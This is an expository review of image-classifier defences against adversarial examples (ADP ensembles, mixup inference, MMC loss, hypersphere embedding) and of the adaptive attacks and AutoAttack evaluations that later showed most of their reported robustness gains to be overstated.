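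The diversity term doesn't compete with accuracy on the true class. A member that gives cat 90% and splits the rest equally between dog and frog has exactly the same rescaled vector as one that gives cat 50% and splits the rest the same way. Cross-entropy, for its part, depends only on the probability of the true class. Pang and colleagues proved that with the diversity term alone ($\alpha=0$) the best solution is still full confidence in the true class. But full confidence leaves nothing on the wrong classes for the members to disagree about, and this is why the entropy term is there. It pays the ensemble to keep some probability on them. With both terms, and with $L-1$ divisible by $K$, every member gives the true class the same probability $p$, which solves

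$$p\,\log\frac{(L-1)\,p}{1-p}=\frac{K}{\alpha}$$

For the paper's main setting on CIFAR-10 (three members, ten classes, $\alpha=2$), this gives a true-class probability of about 0.59. Each member assigns about 0.14 to each of three wrong classes and nothing to the other six, and no two members share a wrong class. The method is called "adaptive" because the way the wrong classes are divided among members can differ from one image to the next. The true class still has by far the highest probability, though it is much lower than after ordinary training.

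It is less clear that this arrangement should block attacks. If a change to a cat image makes one member predict dog, another frog and the third truck, the members disagree completely, but their average is still wrong because cat has almost no support. Diversity helps only if the change that fools one member leaves the others predicting cat. The regularizer doesn't require this, because it is computed on unaltered training images and doesn't measure how predictions shift when the image changes.

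### What the authors measured

Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of three 20-layer ResNets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared them with the same networks trained without the regularizer. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the individual ADP members had higher error rates, 9.3% to 9.9% against 8.3% to 8.7%, but the ADP ensemble had a slightly lower one, 6.56% against 6.78%. With five members, training with ADP took about 11% longer per pass through the data.

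They attacked the ensembles with full knowledge of the weights. Here are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10. Perturbation limits are fractions of the full pixel range, so 0.02 is about 5/255. MIM is PGD with momentum. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, $c$ sets how much the search favours fooling the model over keeping the change small.

| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
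| FGSM, 0.04 | 19.4% | 41.9% | 46.2% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| MIM, 0.02 | 7.4% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, $c=0.1$ | 18.8% | 19.2% | 25.6% |

Under PGD at 0.01 the full method gained 25 points, and the entropy term alone (middle column) supplied almost 20 of them. The diversity term accounted for most of the gain under the Carlini–Wagner attack (last row) and under JSMA, an attack that changes relatively few pixel values. Pang and colleagues observed that the entropy term by itself already made the members much more diverse, since networks that assign some probability to the wrong classes are unlikely to distribute it identically. That may be so, but the term alone also acts much like label smoothing, a common technique that trains networks towards less than full confidence. The paper doesn't include an ensemble trained with ordinary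 label smoothing, so its results can't separate the two effects.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD at 0.01 rose from 11.7% to 18.3%. The authors attributed the smaller gain to the number of classes, which leaves very little probability on each wrong one. With five members instead of three on CIFAR-10, the ordinary ensemble's accuracy under PGD at 0.01 rose to 37.4% while the ADP ensemble's fell to 44.2%, reducing ADP's advantage from 25 points to under 7. Adding ADP to adversarial training raised an ensemble's accuracy under PGD at 0.02 from 32.8% to 36.2%.

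In these tests of whole ensembles, PGD and MIM ran for only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. The largest limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.02, below the usual 8/255 (about 0.031), though separate tests of transfer between members used 0.05. Pang and colleagues did not try longer runs, gradient-free attacks or an attack designed around the regularizer. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that they also had not tested an adaptive black-box attack, in which the attacker builds a substitute for the defended model and transfers examples from it, although the method was meant to resist transfer.

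### Later ensemble defences that tested ADP

Longer runs of the same attacks removed most of the gain. *TRS* (2021), a paper on a competing ensemble defence, tested ADP as a baseline with 50 steps of PGD. ADP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.0% at 0.01 and 0.1% at 0.02, compared with 48.4% and 30.4% in the ADP paper, which used ten steps. The two papers report similar accuracy under the one-step FGSM at 0.02 (58.8% and 61.7%), so a badly trained copy of ADP is unlikely to explain the gap under PGD.

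ADP also did little to stop attacks from transferring between ensemble members. Yang and colleagues attacked one member at a time with 50-step PGD at about 8/255 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the others. Between 60% and 70% of the attacks that worked on one ADP member also worked on another. The researchers concluded that diversity in predictions is a poor indicator of diversity in weaknesses. They also described ADP ensembles as still highly non-robust, citing adaptive attacks published earlier in 2020.

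Their own method, DVERGE, targets the weaknesses directly. For each member, it slightly alters a photograph until the member's internal features resemble those of an unrelated photograph, then trains the other members to give the altered picture its original label. This discourages them from relying on the patterns that misled the first member. The rate at which attacks transferred between members fell to between 3% and 6%. Accuracy under direct attack on the whole ensemble remained "still quite low", and they recommended adding adversarial training. The combination kept more clean accuracy than adversarial training alone, but it did worse against large changes from an attacker who knew the weights.

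*TRS* offers a theoretical reason why disagreement is not enough. For two networks and a targeted attack that may move the image by a distance $\varepsilon$, it bounds the probability that the attack fools both:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\le\frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big)-\kappa\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the networks' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either network assigns to the target class on a clean image, $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the gradients, $S$ is the greatest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients, and $\kappa$ limits how quickly the gradients change. The bound holds only while the denominator is positive. Making identical gradients perpendicular takes $S$ from 1 to 0, which reduces the factor in the large brackets only from 2 to about 1.71. Making the gradients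 shorter and slower to change lowers the bound more. If their boundaries bend, two networks can have perpendicular gradients at an image and still share an adversarial example a short distance away.

The experiments fit this account. A version of TRS that only made the members' gradients perpendicular scored 56.1% under FGSM at 0.02 and 0.0% under 50-step PGD at 0.01. The full version, which also searches near each training image for the point where the gradients are longest and shortens them there, scored 50.5% under the same PGD attack and 15.1% at 0.02. Searching for a worst nearby point is close to adversarial training. The defences that held up better than ADP did so partly by borrowing from adversarial training, which ensembles were meant to replace.

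*Two is Better than One* (2025), on ensembles of compact networks, still uses ADP as a component in one version of its method. The loss printed in that paper adds the log-diversity term, whereas the original subtracts it. Adding the term would reward ensemble members for agreeing, so the sign is probably a misprint.

### Mixup, in training and at test time

The second defence needs only one network, trained with a technique called mixup. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained networks on blends of two randomly chosen examples, with the labels blended in the same proportion:

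$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

A picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label 70% cat, 30% truck. Mixup draws a new $\lambda$ at random for each blend. The network learns to change its predictions roughly linearly between training images, and it usually becomes more accurate. On CIFAR-10, mixup reduced a WRN-28-10's error from 3.8% to 2.7%. But the network doesn't become robust. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, a ten-step attack that changed pixel values by at most 4/255 caused 99.6% error with mixup and 99.9% without.

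Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, argued that the straight-line behaviour was going to waste at test time. Their method, MI for short, blends the input $x$ with a clean image $x_s$, classifies the blend, repeats this with other clean images and averages the predictions. They used 30 blends, which means 30 runs of the network for each image. If the input is an original image $x_0$ plus an adversarial change $\delta$, then

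$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x_s=\big[\lambda x_0+(1-\lambda)x_s\big]+\lambda\delta$$

The change shrinks to $\lambda$ times its original size, so at $\lambda=0.5$ a change of 8/255 becomes 4/255. It is also added to the blend in square brackets, although the attacker designed it for $x_0$.

Shrinkage is less of an advantage than it sounds, because the original image fades by the same factor. To see when blending helps, Pang and colleagues split the prediction into a part $H$ that mixes in exact proportion and an extra pull $G$ caused by the attack:

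$$F(\tilde x)=\lambda H(x_0)+(1-\lambda)H(x_s)+G(\lambda\delta;\tilde x_0)$$

Here $\tilde x_0$ is the blend without the adversarial change. The defence works when the pull shrinks more than in proportion to $\lambda$, either because weakening the change reduces its effect disproportionately or because the change has little effect on an unfamiliar picture. If the pull shrank only in proportion to $\lambda$, all the scores would scale down together and the wrong class would stay ahead, apart from the contribution of $x_s$.

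The choice of $x_s$ also matters. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, $\lambda=0.5$, and blending removes the attack's effect entirely. MI-PL blends the input with images of the predicted class, so each blend is half cat and half real dog. Even in this ideal case, the two classes tie at 0.5 and the attack is only half undone. MI-OL instead draws images from every class except the predicted one, so dog gets 0 and cat gets 0.5 plus a ninth of the other half, about 0.56 in total.

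The ranking reverses on an unattacked image of a cat. MI-PL blends it with other cats and leaves the probability of "cat" at 1, while MI-OL lowers it to 0.5 (the other classes get about 0.06 each). MI-PL is therefore more useful for detecting attacks, because a sharp fall in confidence after blending suggests one. A third version, MI-Combined, uses MI-PL to flag suspicious images and applies MI-OL only to those.

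### How mixup inference scored

Pang and colleagues tested MI with ResNet-50 networks on 1,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 8/255. They compared it with other ways of disturbing the input at test time: added noise, random rotation, and two methods based on random cropping and resizing. They also tried it on networks from interpolated adversarial training, which combines mixup with adversarial training. These are results on CIFAR-10 under untargeted PGD:

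| Training | Processing at test time | Clean | 10 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | none | 93.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Mixup | best random-cropping method | 83.3% | 31.2% | 28.3% |
| Mixup | MI-OL | 83.9% | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| Mixup | MI-Combined | 82.9% | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | none | 89.7% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | best random-cropping method | 83.9% | 60.9% | 60.3% |
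| Interpolated adversarial training | MI-OL | 84.2% | 64.5% | 63.3% |

These figures assume an "oblivious" attacker, who aimed the adversarial examples at the bare network without knowing that the inputs would be blended. The table therefore measures how well attacks on an undefended model transfer to a defended one. Nearly any disturbance helps against such an attacker. With interpolated adversarial training, MI-OL gained 20.8 points at 200 steps, compared with 17.8 for random cropping. On CIFAR-100, the lead over the best cropping method was 1.2 points. Without adversarial training, MI-OL did worse than cropping on CIFAR-10, and only MI-Combined did slightly better.

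When inputs went through MI-OL, the network trained with mixup reached 18.3% at 200 steps, while one trained without mixup reached only 6.1%. This is some evidence that the straight-line behaviour contributes, but that behaviour is far from exact. In theory, MI-OL should classify clean CIFAR-10 images correctly whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1. At $\lambda=0.5$, however, it lowered the mixup network's clean accuracy by ten points.

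Pang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about MI. Because MI averages predictions over random blends, the attacker should follow the gradient of that average, estimated from a sample of blends at each step. The paper's appendix describes this attack, which sums the gradients before taking the sign. The main text instead describes averaging the perturbations computed from each blend, which may not produce the change that most harms the averaged prediction. Pang and colleagues reported the results in a chart that plots MI-OL's accuracy against the number of blends the attacker sampled. They ran no black-box attacks because, they said, earlier work had already shown that randomness was effective against such attacks. They concluded that MI still improved robustness under a strong adaptive attack, but other researchers challenged this claim in 2020 with their own attacks.

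## 2020: the three defences under adaptive attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen recently published defences and bypassed all of them. Three came from Zhu's group. The MMC loss pulls features towards fixed class centres. ADP trains the members of an ensemble to differ in the probabilities they assign to the wrong classes. Mixup inference averages predictions over blends of the input with other images.

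Most of the thirteen papers had already reported some kind of adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether these tests were good enough. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on gradient masking, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had called such a test a necessary part of any proposed defence. Tramèr and colleagues counted the share of defences that included one, and found that it rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

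### How the study chose and attacked its targets

The researchers considered only papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and wanted each defence to illustrate a clear idea. When two defences relied on the same idea, or seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the researchers chose only one. They picked MMC to represent defences that replace the cross-entropy loss, and expected it to hold up well because it strengthened the Tsinghua group's 2018 method. ADP was one of three ensembles on the list. They were interested in mixup inference because random defences are hard to test, and this one adds randomness by mixing the input with very different images.

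They published results for every defence they selected, so the list doesn't leave out any that withstood the attacks. The list isn't a random sample of the field, and the Tsinghua group's three entries out of thirteen don't show that it tested its work less carefully than others did.

For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down guesses about what the original test might have missed, and tried the simplest attack based on those guesses, usually PGD with a better loss or better settings. They wanted a loss that gradient steps could easily increase and that was consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes a stronger attack. If a loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimiser can maximise it and still produce an image that the network classifies correctly.

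When a good untargeted loss was hard to write down, they used a multi-targeted attack. On CIFAR-10, this means running nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each wrong class. The multi-targeted attack succeeds if any of the nine does.

### MMC: aiming at every wrong centre

Pang and colleagues had reported 24.8% accuracy for a 32-layer MMC network without adversarial training, under untargeted PGD at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first looked at the network's class scores. The largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which fits the design, since the squared distance between any two centres is about 222. Cross-entropy gradients vanish when the gaps are this large. Dividing all the scores by a large constant, which shrinks the gaps without changing which class scores highest, reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. Rescaling shouldn't affect a sound attack, so they looked for a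 better loss.

At test time, an MMC network picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's feature $z(x)$. The adaptive attack therefore used PGD to minimise $\|z(x)-\mu_i\|^2$, the squared distance to the centre of class $i$, for each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255.

Pang and colleagues had adapted PGD to the MMC loss, and their 24.8% comes from the adapted version. The study is therefore not quite right that the original paper used standard attacks on cross-entropy and did not analyse adaptive ones. Pang and colleagues' untargeted attack maximised the distance from the true class's centre $\mu_y$. This objective is inconsistent because a feature can move away from the centre without crossing a boundary.

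It also gives the attack a poor start. By the chain rule, the gradients of the untargeted and targeted objectives with respect to the image are

$$\nabla_x\,\tfrac12\|z(x)-\mu_y\|^2=J^{\top}\big(z(x)-\mu_y\big),\qquad \nabla_x\,\tfrac12\|z(x)-\mu_i\|^2=J^{\top}\big(z(x)-\mu_i\big)$$

where the matrix $J$ records how much each coordinate of the feature changes with each pixel value. MMC training makes $z(x)-\mu_y$ as small as it can. For an image that the network has learned well, the untargeted attack therefore sets off in whatever direction the feature's small leftover error happens to point. PGD's sign operation restores the size of the step, but it can't supply a better direction. In the targeted gradient, $z(x)-\mu_i$ has a length of about 14.9 from the start, and following the gradient downhill moves the feature towards a wrong class.

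Pang and colleagues also had a targeted attack, whose objective differed only by a factor of one half from that of the attack that later broke the defence. It still left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The clearest difference between the two attacks is the number of targets. Pang and colleagues' formula has a single target label $y_t$ for each image, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class. If each attempt had an independent 26.6% chance of failing, only 0.5% of images would survive attempts at four targets. Real attempts aren't independent, since an image that resists one target probably resists others too, but the calculation shows how quickly extra targets can lower accuracy. The study doesn't compare the two attacks, so other settings may have contributed.

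The 2018 paper on gradient masking had already recommended running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that works best against it. But Pang and colleagues reported targeted and untargeted results in separate columns, so a reader can't tell how many images would have survived both.

### ADP: letting the attack finish

Tramèr and colleagues did not need a new loss to attack ADP. They saw nothing in its training objective that would hide gradients, so they expected standard attacks to work if run properly. They noticed two odd results in the paper by Pang and colleagues. At a perturbation limit of 0.02, the ADP ensemble had 30.4% accuracy under PGD, higher than the 27.8% of a network with adversarial training. The basic iterative method (BIM) also tended to do more damage than PGD, although the two differ only in that BIM starts from the original image and PGD from a random point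 near it.

Both results suggested that the original test's ten small steps had not been enough. Tramèr and colleagues started from the authors' own evaluation code and trained weights, at the smaller limit of 0.01, and made the attack stronger in stages:

| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD test, 10 steps | 48.4% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
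| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

Changing the step size alone removed almost half of the reported accuracy. Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, so it had converged, and removing the last few percentage points took a different kind of attack. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image well outside the perturbation limit and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. PGD works outwards from the original and can miss adversarial examples that this attack finds.

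The ADP paper tested many attacks, but BIM, PGD and the momentum method MIM are so similar that if one stalls, the others usually do too. A long list of similar attacks therefore gives less assurance than it seems to. Tramèr and colleagues used the ADP authors' released weights, so a faulty reimplementation can't explain the fall to 0%.

### Mixup inference: averaging before the step

Pang and colleagues had argued that mixup inference would be harder to attack adaptively than defences that add noise, because each blend moves the input a long way in a random direction. Their best network, trained with interpolated adversarial training, kept about 63% accuracy when the attacker ignored the blending and about 57% when the attacker accounted for it. Tramèr and colleagues took the small gap as a warning, because an attacker who knows the defence should usually do much better than one who doesn't.

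The paper described its adaptive attack in two different ways, and the released code showed which one the authors had run. The code made several adversarial examples separately and averaged their changes to the image. If two of three attacks change a colour value by +8 and the third changes it by −8, the average change is about +2.7, only a third of what is allowed. The averaged change also isn't guaranteed to fool the model, because each attack targeted its own blend and none targeted the combined prediction.

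The new attack treated the defence as a single function. For class scores $h$ and $K$ clean images $s_k$, the defended network's output is

$$\hat h(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}h\big(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)s_k\big)$$

Tramèr and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on a loss computed from $\hat h$, with gradients passing through the blending step. They took 50 steps of size 1/255, used as many blends as the defence does, and drew new clean images at every step. This attack combines the gradients from different blends before choosing a direction, so it can change a colour value by the full +8 if that works best across the blends. It reduced accuracy to 43.9%.

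The original paper reported 42.5% accuracy for the same network without mixup inference, 1.4 points below the 43.9% with it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 42.5% comes from a 200-step attack and the 43.9% from a 50-step attack. Without mixup inference, the network had 46.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack, so the two might well have equal accuracy at 50 steps. The researchers also thought that more steps or repeats would lower the defended score further, but they didn't run them because each step takes so much computation with the blending included. On clean images, mixup inference had lowered this network's accuracy by more than five points.

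They tested only MI-OL, the version that blends the input with images from other classes, because the authors had suggested it in private correspondence. They didn't test the network trained with mixup alone. Its accuracy had much less room to fall, since it was already down to 18.3% against an attacker who ignored the blending.

### Why careful tests fell short

These attacks used tools that were already standard, such as PGD, targeted losses, repeated runs and gradients through a random defence. Tramèr and colleagues called the problem "methodological rather than technical". They thought researchers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out what should change for the new one. They put part of the blame on attack papers like their own, which typically presented only the final attack, so readers couldn't learn how the attackers had found it or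 what they had tried first. Their study therefore also describes failed attempts, such as rescaling the MMC scores.

The three Tsinghua papers only partly fit this account. The MMC paper did include an attack designed for its own loss, but its checks with more steps and a black-box method kept the same inconsistent objective. The ADP paper used many attacks but stopped each of them early. The mixup inference paper's appendix describes a better attack than the one in its code. A single rule wouldn't have caught all of these mistakes, and the researchers who attacked these defences warned against treating their attacks as templates for testing others.

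Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind all thirteen defences and offered to share code or adversarial examples. They received replies about twelve of the papers, all confirming that the new results were accurate. The study doesn't name the exception, but the twelve must include at least two of the three Tsinghua papers.

### With and without adversarial training

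The study attacked MMC and ADP only in versions trained without adversarial examples. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tested each defence trained both with and without adversarial examples in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for MMC and 0.02 for ADP. The table omits results for FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

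| Network | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | PGD on cross-entropy | Targeted PGD on score gaps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC, 110-layer ResNet | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| MMC with adversarial training, 32-layer ResNet | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
| ADP | 93.44% | 30.4% | 0.18% | 0.01% | 88.55% | 0.00% |
| ADP with adversarial training | 91.22% | 34.0% | 5.02% | 1.74% | 29.52% | 1.02% |

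For MMC without adversarial training, PGD on cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while the gradient-free Square Attack left only 35.82%, a strong sign of gradient masking. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% accuracy for this network under their adapted objective, which was a big improvement on cross-entropy but still missed the remaining adversarial examples.

The attack that found them maximises a loss built from gaps between scores. With $h_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th largest score and $t$ for the target class, the loss is

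$$-\frac{h_y-h_t}{h_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(h_{(3)}+h_{(4)}\big)}$$

Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves this fraction unchanged, so MMC's huge gaps do no harm, even though nobody designed the loss for MMC. An MMC network's scores are negative squared distances to the centres, up to a constant factor. The numerator $h_y-h_t$ is therefore zero exactly where the feature is equally far from the true centre and the target centre, which is the boundary the attacker wants to cross.

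MMC's accuracy fell to zero without adversarial training but was 43.48% with it. That was still 11.5 points below the reported figure. Eleven other CIFAR-10 networks scored higher in Croce and Hein's tests at 8/255, and none of them fell more than six points below its reported accuracy. The adversarially trained MMC network scored about the same as two networks that used no special loss: the original PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues, at 44.04%, and a ResNet-18 from a paper on faster adversarial training, at 43.21%. All three differ in architecture and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

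A fairer comparison would use the 32-layer ResNet that Pang and colleagues trained adversarially with cross-entropy. In their tests, it scored 53.9% under untargeted PGD, against 55.0% for MMC. Croce and Hein didn't include it. If it had lost five points under AutoAttack, it would have scored about 49%, well ahead of MMC. This estimate is a guess based on how similar networks behaved, but it makes MMC's original 1.1-point advantage hard to believe and suggests the MMC loss may have made adversarial training slightly worse.

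Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the defences they examined were less robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training alone. A plausible reason is that a network learns to resist only the adversarial examples it sees, so if a defence makes the training attack less effective, the network learns less from it. This could also help explain why ADP's adversarially trained ensemble fell from 34.0% to 1.02%, though neither study investigated the cause.

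These attacks assume that the attacker can see the network's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* describes it as an open question whether defences that fail under this assumption might still help against a weaker attacker. Square Attack on its own left the ordinary ADP ensemble with 88.55% accuracy, but that was a single random search with 5,000 queries per image, and an adaptive black-box attack might lower it further.

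Tramèr and colleagues allowed that some version of the ideas behind the defences might improve robustness, provided that a strong adaptive test confirmed it. But their results and AutoAttack's rule out the claim that MMC or ADP can make a network robust without adversarial training. MMC and mixup inference might still add a small gain to adversarial training, but showing this would require running the same strong attack on matched networks with and without the defence.

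## 2020: hypersphere embedding inside adversarial training

MMC and ADP had both failed as substitutes for adversarial training. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) kept adversarial training and changed only how the network turns a feature into class scores. The new scoring comes from CosFace, a face-recognition method that compares features by direction and ignores their length.

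### Scores made of angles

An ordinary final layer scores each class as $W_l\cdot z$ plus a constant called the bias, where $W_l$ is the class's weight vector. Without the bias, the score is

$$W_l\cdot z=\|W_l\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_l$$

where $\theta_l$ is the angle between the feature $z$ and the weight vector. So a score can rise because either vector gets longer or because the angle between them gets smaller. Hypersphere embedding (HE) drops the bias and makes three more changes:

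- Feature normalisation divides $z$ by its length.
- Weight normalisation divides each $W_l$ by its length, which leaves $\cos\theta_l$ as the score.
- The angular margin $m$ lowers the true class's cosine by a fixed amount during training.

All the vectors now lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the network still learns the class directions, which MMC fixed in advance. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{l\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_l}}$$

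with $s=15$ and $m=0.2$ on CIFAR-10. The scale $s$ is needed because cosines only run from −1 to 1. Without it, a feature lying exactly on its class vector would get a probability of only about 25%, even with the ten class vectors spread as far apart as possible.

Take a cat image with three possible classes and cosines of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and −0.2 for truck:

| Scores used | Cat | Dog | Truck | Loss |
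|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosines | 45.7% | 33.8% | 20.5% | 0.784 |
| Scaled by 15 | 98.9% | 1.1% | under 0.1% | 0.011 |
| Scaled by 15, margin 0.2 | 81.7% | 18.2% | under 0.1% | 0.202 |

The margin makes the loss about 18 times larger, even though the image is already classified correctly. To bring the loss back to 0.011, the score for cat would have to exceed the score for dog by 0.5 instead of 0.3. At test time, the model drops the margin and predicts the class with the smallest angle.

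### The argument for normalising

Pang and colleagues began with the attack. Suppose dog is the only serious rival to cat. Cat's lead is then

$$(W_{\text{cat}}-W_{\text{dog}})\cdot z=\|W_{\text{cat}}-W_{\text{dog}}\|\,\|z\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the feature and the difference of the two weight vectors. If the difference has length 1, the feature has length 10 and $\cos\varphi$ is 0.5, the lead is 5. Halving the feature's length cuts the lead to 2.5, and the network still answers cat. Turning the feature until $\cos\varphi$ is −0.1 makes the lead −1, and the network answers dog. Only the turn can cause a mistake, but the gradient that an ordinary attack follows contains both effects:

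$$\nabla_x\big(\|z\|\cos\varphi\big)=\cos\varphi\,\nabla_x\|z\|+\|z\|\,\nabla_x\cos\varphi$$

The first term only changes the length. PGD keeps only the sign of the total for each pixel value, so wherever the length term is larger than the other term and has the opposite sign, that value moves in the wrong direction. Feature normalisation removes the length term, so training should get stronger adversarial examples from the same number of steps.

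To check this, Pang and colleagues attacked an ordinary WRN-34-10 with and without feature normalisation in the attack's loss. Normalising lowered accuracy from 67.09% to 62.89% after one attack step and from 50.37% to 33.75% after two. But dividing by the feature's length also shrinks the scores of an overconfident network, which can help a cross-entropy attack for other reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

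*Angular Gradient Sign Method* (2025) makes a similar observation about hyperbolic networks, which place features in a curved space. The part of the gradient that changes a feature's direction accounted for most of the attack's effect. The attack was more efficient, but training on the resulting examples brought only modest robustness and lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

The rest of the argument is that normalisation gives harder images, which in adversarial training are mostly the attacked ones, a larger share of each weight update. An ordinary network can keep lowering its loss on an easy image indefinitely just by lengthening the feature. A normalised network has to improve the angle instead, and because a cosine can't exceed 1, easy images soon contribute little. Pang and colleagues measured the loss gradients during training and found that HE raised the gradients on attacked images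 relative to those on clean ones.

Normalising the class weights is meant to deal with attacks that affect classes unevenly. An untargeted attack turns dogs into cats more often than into planes, so confusing examples are more common for some classes than for others. Classes with many or easy examples tend to get longer weight vectors, and the attacked images make those lengths fluctuate. Normalising fixes the lengths, so training can only adjust the vectors' directions.

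The cosine changes fastest at 90 degrees, so an adversarial example with an angle far beyond that gets less weight than one near the boundary. A modified version, m-HE, avoids this by using the negative angle $-\theta$ as the score, which changes at the same rate everywhere. It did slightly better than HE in the methods that train only on adversarial examples, and usually slightly worse in TRADES and other methods that also train on clean ones.

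### The CIFAR-10 results

Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 networks for 100 epochs, with ten attack steps per image and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives the results for PGD-AT, tested at a nearly identical limit of 0.031. The adaptive attack puts $s$ and $m$ back into the loss that PGD maximises. It applies only to the HE network, so the adaptive rows compare the HE network under this attack with the baseline under ordinary PGD.

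| Test | PGD-AT | PGD-AT with HE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.75% | 86.19% | −0.56 |
| PGD-20 | 53.97% | 59.36% | +5.39 |
| PGD-500 | 51.63% | 57.59% | +5.96 |
| FAB | 51.23% | 54.45% | +3.22 |
| Feature attack | 52.38% | 52.88% | +0.50 |
| PGD-20, adaptive against HE | 53.97% | 55.25% | +1.28 |
| PGD-500, adaptive against HE | 51.63% | 52.54% | +0.91 |

The feature attack targets the features instead of the cross-entropy loss, and it reduces HE's advantage to half a point. The adaptive attack removes about four of the 5.4 points gained under PGD-20 and five of the six gained under PGD-500. The adaptive figures are still above the baseline, as Pang and colleagues stress, but most of the headline gain came from the choice of attack.

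The results for TRADES are less consistent. HE raised its accuracy from 56.48% to 62.02% under PGD-20 and from 55.09% to 58.13% under the feature attack, but accuracy under FAB stayed at about 53.5%. The paper gives no adaptive PGD result for TRADES.

### Why a better attack shrinks the gain

The standard PGD test applied cross-entropy to the raw cosines, as in the first row of the cat example. The gradient of that loss is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

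$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}=-s\sum_{l\ne y}p_l\,\nabla_x\big(\cos\theta_y-\cos\theta_l\big)$$

where $p_l$ is the probability of class $l$. To fool the network, the attacker needs just one wrong class to overtake the true one. With raw cosines, though, dog gets 62% of the weight and truck 38%, so much of the step goes towards a class with little chance of winning. More classes make this worse. If a ten-class problem had one wrong class at 0.3 and eight at −0.2, the nearest one would get only 17% of the weight. With $s=15$ it would get over 99%.

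The paper's analysis assumes that a single wrong class dominates this sum, which is reasonable at $s=15$ but fails for the raw cosines used in the test. The margin does not affect the attack, because lowering the true class's score multiplies every $p_l$ by the same factor, and PGD's sign step removes that factor. Apart from rounding, the whole drop under the adaptive attack therefore comes from the scale.

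Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, noticed the same weakness from the outside. Among 19 published networks, the HE network was one of two whose highest confidence on any image stayed below 0.51, and they blamed its inflated scores on a loss that barely changes between attack steps. Sign steps don't depend on the size of the gradient, so the spread over wrong classes is probably the larger problem. Their own measurements fit this reading. They ran the same 100-step attack with several losses, and the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the true class with its nearest rival only, closed nearly the whole gap between HE and a plain PGD-AT network by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter:

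| Loss used by the attack | Plain PGD-AT | PGD-AT with HE |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 56.89% | 61.62% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 55.36% | 55.44% |
| Score-gap ratio, as in AutoAttack | 56.00% | 56.28% |
| Schwinn and colleagues' own loss | 54.36% | 54.48% |

HE leads by 4.7 points under cross-entropy and by 0.1 to 0.3 under the other losses.

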